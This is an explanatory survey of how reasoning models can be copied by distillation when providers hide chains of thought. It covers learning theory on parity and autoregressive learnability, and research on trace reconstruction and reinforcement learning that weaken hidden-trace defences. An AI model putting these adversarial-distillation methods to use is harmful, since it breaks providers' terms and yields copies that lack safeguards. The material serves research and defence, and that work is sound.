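# Hidden versus visible chain of thought and the copying of reasoning models by imitation

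## Reasoning traces, distillation and what it means to learn by imitation

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before its final answer. These steps are its chain of thought, and their full, unedited text is a reasoning trace. Since OpenAI hid the reasoning of o1, its first reasoning model, most closed providers have withheld the trace and returned only the answer and a trace summary, a short account of the hidden trace.

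Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) explains that a developer can target particular skills by choosing what to ask the teacher and how often. Companies routinely use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, distinguishes this authorized use from adversarial distillation in its *Issue Brief* (2026). In adversarial distillation, an outsider collects a model's outputs, often against its terms of use, and trains another model on them. The Forum worries that the copy will have the original's capabilities without its safeguards, and it counts chains of thought among the prime targets.

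Whether hiding them helps depends on what a student can get from a trace that it cannot get from an answer.

### One problem in three forms

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) give a small example in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*. They asked GPT-5.4 mini, a commercial OpenAI model that hides its traces, to find the number k that makes ka + b parallel to a − 3b, where a = (1, 2) and b = (−3, 2). Since they could not print the real trace, they trained another model to write a plausible one from the question, the summary and the answer. This is called trace reconstruction, and the result is good enough to show what a trace looks like.

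In the full trace, the model rephrases the question and notes that "same or opposite direction" means that one vector is a multiple of the other. It writes down the vectors, sets ka + b equal to λ(a − 3b) for some unknown λ, and derives k = −1/3. Because λ is negative, it then checks whether a positive λ might give another solution, and concludes that the question allows either sign and the answer stands.

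The summary lists the steps without any numbers (compute one vector, compute the other, set up the proportion, solve) and garbles the first one. The answer is more useful because it includes a short derivation. GPT-5.4 mini gives ka + b = (k − 3, 2k + 2) and a − 3b = (10, −4), equates the ratios (k − 3)/10 and (2k + 2)/(−4), and solves for k.

The answer alone, in the strict sense, is "k = −1/3".

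A student model trained on the full trace gets every small step, including the doubt and the check. One trained on the summary and the worked answer gets the names of the steps and a tidy derivation, but no sign of any wrong turn being considered. One trained on the bare answer gets only a fraction and has to work out how it follows from the question. The full trace is also much longer. OpenAI reports the length of hidden reasoning because it bills for it, and Zhang and colleagues used this to estimate that GPT-5.4 mini's traces are typically about four times as long as its summaries, which have a median length of roughly 590 tokens.

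In learning theory, "answer" usually means a single symbol, but in a commercial product it often means a worked solution, which already shows some of the steps.

### Training on a teacher's text

Language models are trained to predict the next token. At each position in a text, the model uses the preceding tokens to assign a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model to make the token that actually came next more probable. Supervised fine-tuning applies the same training to an already trained model, using a chosen set of examples. In distillation, those examples are the teacher model's outputs.

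If x is the question and y₁, y₂, …, yₙ are the tokens of the teacher's trace and answer joined together, the student's training minimizes the sum

−log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x, y₁) − … − log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

Each term is large when the student gave a low probability to the token the teacher wrote. A trace of 2,500 tokens therefore supplies 2,500 separate corrections. Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, stresses that each token is first the target for the text before it and then part of the input for the text after it. For example, the student can predict the line in the vector problem that sets the two ratios equal without solving the whole problem, because the components of both vectors are already in its input and it needs to make only the next small inference.

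Step-supervised learning trains a student model on examples that include every intermediate step, while answer-only learning uses only questions and their final answers. In the idealized version, an answer-only example has one target token, so the student must learn to produce the answer directly from the question, with no indication of where it went wrong.

One weakness of training on traces is that during training the student always continues from the teacher's text, even where its own guess would have been different (this is called teacher forcing). In use, it has to continue from its own output, including its mistakes. To keep the chance of any error over T steps below ε, Malach requires an error of about ε/T at each step, so each step must be more accurate as the trace gets longer.

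### Reinforcement learning, and why a copier may use both

A model can also improve without a teacher. In reinforcement learning, it tries each problem many times, and training makes the attempts that reached a correct answer more likely and the others less likely. This works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics with known results or code with tests. Even a long attempt provides little information because it is marked only right or wrong, and a model that never succeeds produces no correct attempts to reinforce.

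Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, compared distillation with reinforcement learning by training a range of open models on the same mathematics questions with each method. Reinforcement learning did better in every case but one. Distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat either alone, but they only had enough computing power to test the combination on small models, of up to 3 billion parameters.

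Their explanation uses pass@k, the probability that a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts. Distillation raised pass@k for large k more than reinforcement learning did. The sum above heavily penalizes a student for giving a low probability to anything the teacher wrote, so the student spreads its probability over more possible solutions. It sometimes finds solutions it would never have found before, but it also makes more mistakes. Reinforcement learning then concentrates probability on the attempts that work. A serious copier would probably use both methods, and Interconnects' *The distillation panic* describes distillation in current practice as one part of complex, multi-stage training.

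The kind of text a model imitates matters as much as the training method. In *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, Wei and Kim (2026) study a toy maze in which a path forks into W branches. Each branch has K stages, with L parallel links across each stage, and ends in a leaf. The model must reach a given leaf but picks its branch blindly, so it often has to back out of a wrong one. Supervised fine-tuning on shortest paths teaches it only to go forward. At each stage on the way back, one link continues the retreat and L links send the model forward to the dead end again. To escape, it must pick the retreating link by chance K times in a row, so the expected search time grows as W·Lᴷ.

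A model trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for reaching the goal and a penalty for length, needs time proportional to W·K. With three branches, ten stages and five links, that is about 30, compared with about 29 million, up to constant factors. When Wei and Kim trained a new model on the reinforcement-trained model's traces, including the dead ends, it also learned to backtrack efficiently.

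*LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned an open 32-billion-parameter model on 4,618 correct traces from a reasoning model, and its average score on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 56.7% to 66.3%. When the same model was trained only on the final solutions, with their step-by-step explanations but none of the reasoning steps, it averaged 49.5%, lower than before any fine-tuning. Some of the drop may have come from training the model to skip its own thinking, rather than from its failure to learn the teacher's.

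### What "learnable" means

Learning theory can make the comparison exact. Its standard starting point is a definition the computer scientist Leslie Valiant gave in 1984. Informally, a family of functions is learnable if an efficient procedure can take a modest number of examples of any function in the family and, with high probability, produce a rule that is rarely wrong on new inputs. "Efficient" and "modest" mean that computing time and the number of examples grow no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

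Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, recognized that some functions that are easy to compute could not be learned from examples. A good encryption scheme runs quickly for anyone with the key, but an outsider cannot learn to imitate it even from many inputs and outputs. If the learnable families were as limited as his results suggested, he wrote, complicated concepts would have to be built up from simple ones, and a good teacher would need to identify, name and order the intermediate concepts. A reasoning trace comes close to this kind of teaching.

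*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) separates three questions about learning that people often conflate: whether a model can compute the function at all, whether the examples contain enough information to identify it, and whether a learner can find it in reasonable time. In the paper's setting, a fixed rule reads a string of tokens and appends one more. The rule runs T times, and the last token is the answer. An answer-only learner sees the input and the last token, while a step-supervised learner also sees the tokens in between. Both are tested on predicting the last token for a new input.

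One of their examples uses a very simple rule that takes a weighted sum of the last d bits and outputs 1 if the sum passes a cutoff.

A single application of such a rule cannot compute whether exactly one of two bits is 1. But if the rule is applied repeatedly to its own output, it can simulate any circuit built from units of the same kind, given a suitable encoding of the input and a large enough d and T.

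For a fixed target accuracy, on the order of d² examples are enough to determine the input-output behavior, however long the chain is, even if the learner sees only the answers.

The answers alone determine the function, but no algorithm can find it from them in polynomial time if certain circuits are as hard to learn as theorists believe. Standard cryptographic assumptions, such as the difficulty of inverting RSA encryption, imply that they are. When the steps are visible, a learner can find the function by linear programming, which computers do routinely. Joshi and colleagues consider this gap in computing time perhaps the biggest advantage of training on the chain of thought.

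The number of examples a learner needs, called sample complexity, can also differ. In *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) proved that under step supervision this number does not depend on the length of the chain, for any family of rules with finite VC dimension, a standard measure of richness. For answer-only learning, they found that the number can stay constant as chains lengthen, grow in proportion to their length, or do almost anything in between, depending on the family. Hiding the steps therefore does not always increase the number of examples needed.

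These hardness theorems show only that no efficient procedure succeeds on every function in a family. Someone copying a commercial model needs to succeed only on the problems they care about, and their student model has usually been trained on many worked solutions before it is trained on the teacher's outputs.

### Copying the skill and copying the reasoning

A student model may acquire its teacher's capability without acquiring the teacher's reasoning. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) makes a similar distinction for stolen image classifiers. It calls a copy accurate if it gets the task right, and faithful if it agrees with the original, including where the original is wrong. A thief who wants a working model needs only accuracy. Fidelity is much harder to achieve, and for some networks it takes an exponential number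 of queries.

A student model seems able to learn to reason from traces that contain many errors. When Li and colleagues trained a student only on traces that ended in wrong answers, it still averaged 63.1%, against 66.3% with correct ones. When they replaced 70% of the digits in the correct traces with random digits, the student scored 62.0%, though randomizing every digit reduced the score to 2.7%. Putting the steps in random order lowered it to 56.1%, about what the student scored before this training. The student seems to have learned mostly how to approach a problem, including when to try something, when to check and when to go back. Any other text that shows the same habits might teach them too.

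An attacker therefore has little need for the teacher's exact words. Zhang and colleagues say they cannot tell whether their reconstructed traces match the hidden ones, and that for their purpose it does not matter as long as the student improves. *TraceForge* (2026) also aims for a useful training trace rather than a verbatim one. It adds that written reasoning need not reveal the computation that produced the answer, in which case even a perfect transcript would not show how the teacher works.

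### The question for the cases

In theoretical cases, an imitator's disadvantage from never seeing the trace can be measured in extra examples and computing time. In practical cases, the fair test gives the same student the same questions, varies only the text it learns from (full trace, summary with answer, answer alone, or reconstructed trace), and compares scores after all the training a real copier would do, including reinforcement learning. The comparison should also include the student's scores before it learned from the teacher and after reinforcement learning without a teacher.

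## Learning parity with and without the intermediate steps

Parity is the usual test case for comparing learning with and without intermediate steps, because the rule is simple and the steps make a large difference. The parity of a group of bits is 1 if the group contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. The learner sees strings of random bits, each given with the parity of the bits at a fixed set of secret positions, and has to predict this parity for new strings.

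In the string 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, the four bits in the secret set {1, 3, 4, 7} are all ones, so the parity is 0. An answer-only learner receives the string and the 0. A step-supervised learner also receives the running parity after each secret bit: 1, 0, 1, 0.

Suppose both learners know that the set has four positions, which leaves 70 candidates. The answer rules out 32 of them. The running parity flips at every step, so every secret bit must be a one, and the string has ones only at positions 1, 3, 4 and 7. The steps give away the whole set in a single example. (This string is a lucky one. Most would leave some doubt, and the learner would need a few more.)

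With 20 secret bits among 100, there are about 5.4 × 10²⁰ candidate sets. Each new answer eliminates about half of the remaining wrong sets, so 80 examples almost certainly leave only the right one. But a learner that checked a billion sets per second would need about 17,000 years to check them all.

With the steps, the learner can find one secret bit at a time. Two successive running parities differ by the value of the bit added between them. The learner compares that value with each of the 100 input positions and keeps the position that matches in every example. It checks 100 candidates at each of 20 steps, or 2,000 in total, and about 20 examples are usually enough. The steps reduce the number of examples needed by a factor of four and the number of candidates by a factor of more than 10¹⁷.

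### Why gradient training fails on the answers alone

Neural networks learn by gradient descent rather than by checking candidates one at a time. Gradient descent measures the model's average error over many examples, computes how a small change to each weight would affect that error, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. This works if a partly correct model has a lower error than a completely wrong one.

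In parity, a partly correct set of positions predicts the answer no better than guessing. If a model has found 19 of the 20 secret positions, the last bit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the parity of the other 19 matches the answer exactly half the time. The same is true of any smaller group of the secret bits and of any wrong set of 20.

Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, use a bound that shows how little the gradient depends on the secret set. The variance of the gradient across all possible secret sets is at most F²/N, where N is the number of sets and F is an upper bound on how strongly the model's output responds to its weights. With 20 secret bits among 100, the part of the gradient that depends on the secret is typically no more than about F divided by 23 billion, which is far smaller than ordinary sampling noise.

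The difficulty extends to any method that works only from averages, which theorists call a statistical-query algorithm. Each query returns the average of some quantity over the data, to within a tolerance τ. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that one query can test only about 1/τ² candidate sets. At a tolerance of 1%, that is 10,000 sets per query, so covering all 5.4 × 10²⁰ would take about 5 × 10¹⁶ queries.

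### Where the hardness stops

A learner that can look at examples individually has a much easier time. Let sᵢ be 1 if position i is in the secret set and 0 if not. Each example then gives a linear equation,

s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … + s₁₀₀x₁₀₀ = y (mod 2),

in which the learner knows the x's and y. Slightly more than 100 examples usually determine all the unknowns, and Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving linear equations, finds them in roughly 100³, or a million, operations. An ordinary laptop does this in well under a second.

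Parity with clean answers is therefore hard for gradient and statistical-query learners, but not for every learner. When some answers are wrong, the equations contradict one another, and no known algorithm learns parity efficiently in general. Joshi, Magen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers*, note that the best known algorithm for noisy parity on d bits takes time 2^O(d/log d), which is nearly exponential.

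These results also assume random inputs, whereas someone copying a commercial model chooses the questions. For parity, this removes the difficulty, because the copier can find out which positions count by asking 100 questions, each a string with a single 1 in a different place. Few real skills can be divided so neatly, but a copier can often ask about the parts of a hard problem separately.

### How many steps a trace needs

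*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) gave the first proof that intermediate steps can make an otherwise unlearnable problem learnable for a neural network. In the paper's setup, the secret set contains half of the d input bits, and the steps form a tree. The trace first gives the parity of each pair of secret bits, then the parity of each pair of those results, and so on up to the answer. In the eight-bit example, it would be 0 for bits 1 and 3, 0 for bits 4 and 7, and 0 for the answer. The trace's length grows in proportion to the input's length, or O(d).

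They analyzed a simple recurrent network, which reads a sequence one token at a time and carries a memory forward. Their proof guarantees learning within a number of training updates that grows polynomially with the length of the sequence, but exponentially with the number of earlier tokens that each new token depends on. Each new token depends on two earlier ones when the trace is visible, whereas without the trace the answer depends on d/2 bits at once.

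Wies and colleagues concluded that learning parity takes a polynomial number of updates with the intermediate steps and an exponential number without them. The exponential result holds only for full gradient descent, which averages over all the data at every update. Stochastic gradient descent, which uses a few examples at a time, can learn parity from answers alone if someone sets the starting weights in an elaborate, artificial way.

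They also trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, at the size of the language model BERT-base. It easily learned 32-bit problems when trained with the intermediate steps, but had learned nothing after more than 2 million updates without them.

They left open whether a much shorter trace would be enough. To study this question, Malach defined length complexity, the smallest number of intermediate tokens that a given kind of next-token predictor needs to compute every function in a family. For parity over n bits, Malach reduced this number from O(n) to O(log n) while still using linear predictors, the same kind of weighted-sum rule as in the previous section.

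The saving comes from writing a different trace, such as the number of ones among the secret bits in binary, most significant digit first. With 20 secret bits, the first token is 1 if the count is at least 16. If so, the predictor subtracts 16. The second token is 1 if at least 8 remain, and the predictor continues with 4, 2 and 1. The last token is the parity, because a number is odd exactly when its last binary digit is 1. These five tokens replace 20 running parities, and a linear predictor can produce each of the five. In the eight-bit example, the count is four and the trace is 1, 0, 0.

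Malach also proved that a predictor that can take the parity of up to k bits in one step needs a trace of only about n/k tokens. However, the work needed to learn each step with gradient-type methods grows exponentially with k. The table shows this tradeoff for 20 secret bits among 100, when the trace leaves out some of the running parities and the learner has to search for the group of bits between one parity it includes and the next.

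| Running parities in the trace | Secret bits per step | Candidates per step | Candidates in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 100 | 2,000 |
| 10 | 2 | 4,950 | 49,500 |
| 4 | 5 | about 75 million | about 300 million |
| 2 | 10 | about 1.7 × 10¹³ | about 3.5 × 10¹³ |
| 1 (the answer) | 20 | about 5.4 × 10²⁰ | about 5.4 × 10²⁰ |

Removing half of the steps barely slows the learner down, and even removing 16 of the 20 leaves a search that a computer can finish quickly. The length of a trace is a poor guide to how much it teaches, which depends on how much the learner has to work out between one visible token and the next. The binary count is only one token longer than the trace with four running parities, yet all its steps are easy to learn. A summary that skips only easy inferences could therefore teach nearly as much as the full trace.

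### One gradient update for a transformer

Kim and Suzuki extended the positive result to transformers, in which an attention layer determines how much each position draws on earlier ones and a feedforward layer then transforms the result. They used a greatly simplified transformer with one layer, whose attention depends only on the positions of tokens, not their content. They also fixed the feedforward layer in advance. With bits written as +1 and −1, it takes the average of two bits and outputs their parity, which is +1 if they agree and −1 if they differ.

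The input bits are uniformly random, the size k of the secret set is a power of two, and the trace is the same tree of pairs that Wies and colleagues used. The model only has to learn which two earlier positions to read at each step.

Under these assumptions, one gradient update is enough to learn parity. For any ε > 0 and a large enough number of input bits d, the theorem requires on the order of d^(2+ε) examples, a suitable step size, and teacher forcing, which means the model always continues from the correct earlier steps. After one update from zero weights, the model's error on new inputs is at most on the order of d^(−ε/8), with probability at least 1 − exp(−d^(ε/2)). The proof shows that the gradient is of order 1/d² on the two correct positions and smaller by a factor of order d^(ε/8) on all the others, so a large enough step makes the model attend to the correct pair.

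For 100 input bits, d² is 10,000. Ignoring constant factors, this method needs a hundred times as many examples with the steps as Gaussian elimination needs without them, so the steps make up for a weakness of gradient training.

The matching impossibility result is weaker than it first appears. It assumes that every gradient may contain a small worst-case error. With exponentially many examples, Kim and Suzuki show that training on answers alone makes almost no progress in a polynomial number of updates. With a polynomial number of examples, which is the realistic case, they prove only that the number of updates must grow at least as fast as a small power of d.

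The experiments show a clearer gap. With 32 secret bits among 64 and 100,000 examples, a model trained only on the answers failed completely. A second model had the correct steps as targets but continued from its own output during training. It also failed, because its early errors spoiled the later steps. Training succeeded with teacher forcing, and also with a filter that blocked later steps until the earlier ones were working. Ordinary distillation on full traces uses teacher forcing, so a copier who has the traces trains with a method that worked here.

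*From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (2024) found that transformers need exponentially fewer examples to learn parity when they train on the intermediate steps. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derived a favorable bound for learning the parity of all the input bits with these steps, and a much worse bound without them.

### When only a few examples show the steps

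A copier with no traces at all might hope to discover the steps through reinforcement learning. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (Lyu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies this with a similar one-layer transformer. When every correct step earned a reward, which requires someone who already knows the steps, the model learned the whole chain in one update. When only the final answer earned a reward, the gradient again contained very little information about the secret set.

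A few traces can be enough to change this. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to predict the parity of all the bits in a string. A share p of the training examples showed the running parities, and the rest gave only the answer. With 50-bit strings and p at 75%, the model soon reached perfect accuracy. With p at 25%, its accuracy was still at chance (50%) after more than 10 million examples.

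That score doesn't show what the model had learned, because it comes from greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most probable next token. When the researchers instead sampled tokens according to their probabilities, the model wrote a full, correct trace about a quarter of the time and a one-token guess otherwise. Its accuracy was then p + (1 − p)/2, or 62.5%.

Greedy decoding changes from failure to success when p reaches one third. The first token of a full trace is simply the first input bit. A one-token guess happens to equal that bit half the time. Once the model has written it, the probability that it is in the middle of a full trace is therefore

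p / (p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p/(1 + p).

This is more than one half only if p is more than one third. When p is below one third, the most probable next token ends the answer, so the model stops after one bit.

Reinforcement learning removes the obstacle quickly. Full traces always end in the right answer and guesses are right half the time, so the odds of a full trace double in every round if training keeps only the correct attempts. A 25% share of full traces rises to 40% after one round, which is above the threshold. A 1% share takes six rounds to pass it. In the experiments with p at 25%, accuracy went from chance to 100% after training on very few additional sequences, as the typical output grew from one token to 50.

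Tsilivis and colleagues proved a version of this for a chain of linear predictors. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of (1 − p)/p, and the total training stays polynomial as long as p is not exponentially small. The proof assumes a reward that checks every step of a full trace, but in the transformer experiments, rewarding only the final answer usually worked as well.

The model has to learn to write correct traces before reinforcement learning begins. When it began too early, the outputs sometimes grew longer without becoming correct. In a similar test on multiplying seven-digit numbers, with traces in only 10% of the examples, the model never learned the procedure, so reinforcement learning had nothing to amplify. A short test with a Llama language model on school mathematics, with traces in 5% of the examples, followed the same pattern as parity.

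If other skills behave like parity, hiding most traces is much less effective at preventing imitation than hiding all of them. A copier who sees the trace for one answer in a hundred has to ask more questions to collect enough traces, but then needs only a few extra rounds of reinforcement learning.

### Learning without a teacher's steps, and from mixed ones

Several papers from 2026 study how well a model can learn when the intermediate steps are missing or come from different sources. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) trains a model on the parity of the first bit, then the first two, then the first three, and so on. At each stage, the model can store its result in an internal token that it uses at the next stage. It never sees a trace, yet it does substantially better on secret-set parity than a model trained on the same progression without the tokens. The paper's theory covers only the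 parity of all the bits and assumes that each stored result is perfectly correct. The method also needs answers to the smaller problems, and those answers contain much of what a trace would show.

Easier problems play a similar role in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026). A simplified transformer has to follow a path through a graph and earns a reward only for the correct final answer. The paper proves that it learns to write out the path one point at a time if enough of the training problems are short. As the share of short problems goes to zero, learning becomes infeasible. A copier can write easy problems without the teacher's help, so they offer a way around hidden traces, and Lyu and colleagues' result for parity does not rule it out.

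A student also does not have to keep writing out the steps after learning from them. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) proved that a simplified one-layer transformer can first learn parity from full traces and then, as training removes the steps one at a time, learn to give the answer directly. Finding the same direct solution from answers alone is computationally hard. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies a similar method that gradually replaces the steps with blank tokens. However, in experiments on simple state machines, models that had internalized more of the steps did worse on inputs unlike their training data.

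Even correct traces can be hard to learn from. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* considers examples from several sources that agree on every answer but take different steps. For the repeated weighted-sum rules described earlier, learning is easy when all the traces come from one source. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, learning with traces from just two sources can be as hard as learning with none, even if the learner knows which source wrote each trace. This happens when the learner cannot tell from a question which source would have answered it.

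The result is about the worst case. In the paper's experiments, transformers still learned parity when the order of the steps varied. A small set of traces from a single source is also enough to restore efficient learning. Someone who distills one commercial model would normally have such a set, unless the provider deliberately varied how the model reasons.

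## Learning any efficient program when its steps are shown

Parity is only one function, and an unusually regular one. Malach proved that a very simple next-token predictor can learn any function that a computer can calculate in reasonable time, as long as the training data show the steps of the calculation. The proof combines facts about learning long chains and about what simple rules can compute when they run repeatedly.

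### Learning a chain one position at a time

In Malach's setting, a predictor h reads the input x and the trace tokens z₁, …, zₜ₋₁ written so far, and outputs token t. Each training example is an input with its complete trace of T tokens, and some predictor in the family H gets every token of every trace right. The family is autoregressively learnable if, for any ε and δ, there is an algorithm that takes m(ε, δ) examples and returns, with probability at least 1 − δ, a predictor ĥ for which

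Pr[ĥ(x, z₁, …, zₜ₋₁) ≠ zₜ for some t ≤ T] ≤ ε.

A learnable class of programs is efficiently learnable if the learning algorithm runs in polynomial time. One wrong token anywhere in the trace counts as a failure, even if the answer is right.

Malach then gives each position its own family of predictors. If an ordinary learner can learn each family from m(ε, δ) examples, the whole chain is learnable from m(ε/T, δ/T) examples. Every trace contains one training example for each position, with the text so far as the input and the next token as the label. The learner can therefore train a separate predictor for each of the T positions, each to an error of at most ε/T. The probability that at least one predictor errs on a new input is at most the sum of their error probabilities, which is at most ε. Likewise, training each predictor fails with probability at most δ/T, so the probability that at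 least one fails is at most δ.

For a 1% chance of any error over 1,000 steps, each predictor may fail on only 0.001% of inputs. The number of examples usually grows in proportion to 1/ε, so the learner needs roughly 1,000 times as many traces as it would to learn one step with a 1% error. The stricter δ requires far fewer extra traces, because the number grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. If the predictors tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, the chance of any error is lower than the sum of their error rates.

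This guarantee assumes teacher forcing, but it also holds when the predictor continues from its own output. If every prediction on an input would be right given the correct text so far, the predictor gets the first token right, then predicts the second from correct text, and so on to the end. It reproduces the whole trace, including the answer, on at least a 1 − ε share of inputs.

### From weighted sums to computer programs

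A linear predictor scores each possible next token with a weighted sum of the tokens so far, then writes the token with the highest score. If the only tokens are 0 and 1, it writes 1 when a weighted sum reaches some cutoff.

A chain of linear steps can compute a nonlinear function because the predictor has to write either 0 or 1 at each step. If it passed on its raw scores instead, a long chain could compute nothing more than a single linear step could, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum.

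For example, no single weighted sum can determine whether exactly one of two bits a and b is 1, but two sums in sequence can. The predictor first writes a token c, which is 1 if a + b is at least 2 and otherwise 0. It then writes 1 if a + b − 2c is at least 1 and otherwise 0. For the bits 1 and 0, c is 0 and the second sum is 1, so the predictor writes 1. For the bits 1 and 1, c is 1 and the second sum is 0, so it writes 0.

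The same method works for any linear threshold circuit, a network of gates that each output 1 when a weighted sum of their inputs reaches a cutoff. Malach orders the gates so that each comes after the gates that supply its inputs. The predictor writes one gate's output at each step, so a circuit with T gates becomes a trace of T tokens.

Such circuits can do anything an ordinary program can. The standard mathematical model of a computer is the Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of instructions. A textbook construction turns a Turing machine's run on inputs of a given length into a circuit with one layer for each step. Each layer computes the new contents of each tape cell from that cell and its neighbors in the previous layer. The circuit's size grows only polynomially with the machine's running time.

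For any function that a Turing machine computes efficiently, there is a set of traces from which a linear next-token predictor can efficiently learn to approximate that function. This theorem holds partly because linear predictors are efficiently learnable.

In 2022, Wies and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion for a simple recurrent network, showing that it can learn any function computable in polynomial time if it is given enough intermediate steps that each depend on only a few earlier ones. They also proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, every polynomial-time learner given only the answers does barely better than guessing on some of these functions.

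Encryption illustrates why seeing the steps helps so much. A typical cipher adds part of a secret key to the message, scrambles the result, and repeats this several times. An outsider learns nothing useful about the key from the finished ciphertext alone. But if a trace shows the message just before and just after the cipher adds part of the key, the outsider can subtract one from the other to get that part.

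In *Position*, Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025) derive essentially the same theorem from a property they call compositional sparsity. Every efficiently computable function breaks down into polynomially many parts, each depending on only a few variables. A learner can learn the whole function if it has training data for every part, which a complete trace provides.

### Malach's experiments

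Malach's experiments date from 2023 and are now mainly of historical interest. A linear model with 162 million parameters learned to continue texts from TinyStories, a collection of short stories in simple words. GPT-4 graded 50 of its continuations, which averaged 6.3 out of 10 for grammar and 5.2 for plot. A transformer with only 1 million parameters scored 6.9 and 5.6. The linear model often wrote coherent sentences, but the stories contain no hidden calculation, so this tested linear predictors rather than intermediate steps.

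The second experiment tested multiplication of two four-digit numbers. The network had 775 million parameters and no attention layers, and its training traces listed all 16 products of single digits before adding them up. It got the exact answer for 96.9% of the number pairs it had not trained on. Goat, a 7-billion-parameter transformer that other researchers had fine-tuned on less detailed steps, also scored 96.9%. Without special training, GPT-4 scored 5.3% and GPT-3.5 scored 1.2%.

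Malach tailored the format of the traces to the network. Each pair of digits to be multiplied was a single token, and padding with zeros kept all the sequences the same length. A 70-million-parameter transformer trained on the same traces got only 72% of the individual digits right. Malach did not report training the same network on the products alone, so the experiment does not show how much of the benefit came from the steps rather than the format.

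### What the theorem takes for granted

The theorem guarantees that a suitable set of traces exists. In the proof, the traces come from a linear predictor that already simulates the target program, so the program must be available before it can be learned this way. The result therefore doesn't help with discovering a new algorithm, but the assumption is natural for distillation, where the teacher already has the skill and writes the traces. Malach notes that the difficulty of learning has moved into the data, and that long traces may be expensive or impossible to obtain.

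The traces must also be correct and in a form the learner can follow. Malach's traces record every gate of a circuit in a fixed order. A commercial reasoning model writes prose of varying length, makes mistakes, and skips steps it can work out without writing them down. If it skips too much, the learner can no longer easily learn to predict the next token from the visible text.

The least realistic assumption is that every position has its own predictor, whereas a language model uses the same weights at every position. With separate predictors, learning to predict token 500 doesn't help with token 501, and an extra line near the start of a trace would shift every later token to the wrong predictor.

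### One rule for every step

Joshi and colleagues removed this assumption. In their theory, a single rule generates every token, and the learner has to find only that rule. They hoped that the number of examples needed would then depend on the rule's complexity and hardly at all on how many times the rule runs.

The table gives their upper bounds, omitting factors that depend only on the required accuracy and confidence. The VC dimension D of a family of rules is the largest number of inputs on which those rules can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s.

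| Family of rules | Examples with answers only | Examples with steps shown |
|---|---|---|
| N different rules | log N | log N |
| VC dimension D | D × T | D × log T |
| Weighted sums of the last d bits | d² or d × T, whichever is smaller | d² or d × log T, whichever is smaller |

With D = 100 and T = 1,000, the second row gives 100,000 examples without the steps and about 700 with them. Some families require roughly the larger number when the steps are hidden. Joshi and colleagues constructed a family for which any learner given fewer than DT/2 examples, with only the answers shown, is likely to be wrong on at least a quarter of new inputs.

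The bounds come from counting how many patterns the family of rules can produce on the training data. If there are few, a rule that fits all the data is unlikely to fit by luck. When the steps are visible, m traces of T steps contain mT points at which the rule chooses a token. Sauer's lemma limits a family of VC dimension D to roughly (mT)ᴰ patterns on those points. The number of examples needed depends on the logarithm of this count, so T appears only as log T.

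When the steps are hidden, the learner does not know what text the rule was applied to after the first token. The hidden part could be any of about 2ᵀ strings, so the count must cover m × 2ᵀ possible points for each set of m inputs. The logarithm of 2ᵀ is proportional to T, so the length matters much more when the steps are hidden than when they are shown.

For the weighted sums in the last row, when d = 100 and T = 1,000, 10,000 examples are enough without the steps and about 700 are enough with them. Both figures are upper bounds, so Joshi and colleagues do not know whether the number of examples needed really differs, but they did prove a difference in computing time.

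When the steps are visible, each token gives one inequality for the unknown weights. If the token is 1, the weighted sum of the d bits before it must reach the cutoff, and if it is 0, the sum must be below the cutoff. The learner knows all the bits, so it can collect the inequalities from every trace and use linear programming to find weights that satisfy them. When the steps are hidden, the learner cannot write down these inequalities because it does not know which bits the weights multiplied at the later steps.

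The proof that no other method works assumes that, for some fixed depth, there are threshold circuits of polynomial size that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn from inputs and outputs, even to an error slightly below one half. The cryptographic assumptions mentioned in the opening section imply this. Joshi and colleagues showed that one weighted-sum rule, applied repeatedly, can simulate any such circuit once a quick, fixed procedure has rewritten the input as a longer string. An efficient answer-only learner for repeated weighted sums could therefore learn these circuits from examples with rewritten inputs, which would contradict the assumption.

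This simulation is much harder to build than Malach's because the same weights have to compute every gate. For a circuit with s gates, L layers and n inputs, the rule may have to read up to 2(s + 2)ᴸ(n + 1) bits. With 100 gates, four layers and 100 inputs, that is about 22 billion bits. This is polynomial in s when L is fixed, so the theorem still holds, but it is a poor guide to how hard repeated rules of a practical size are to learn.

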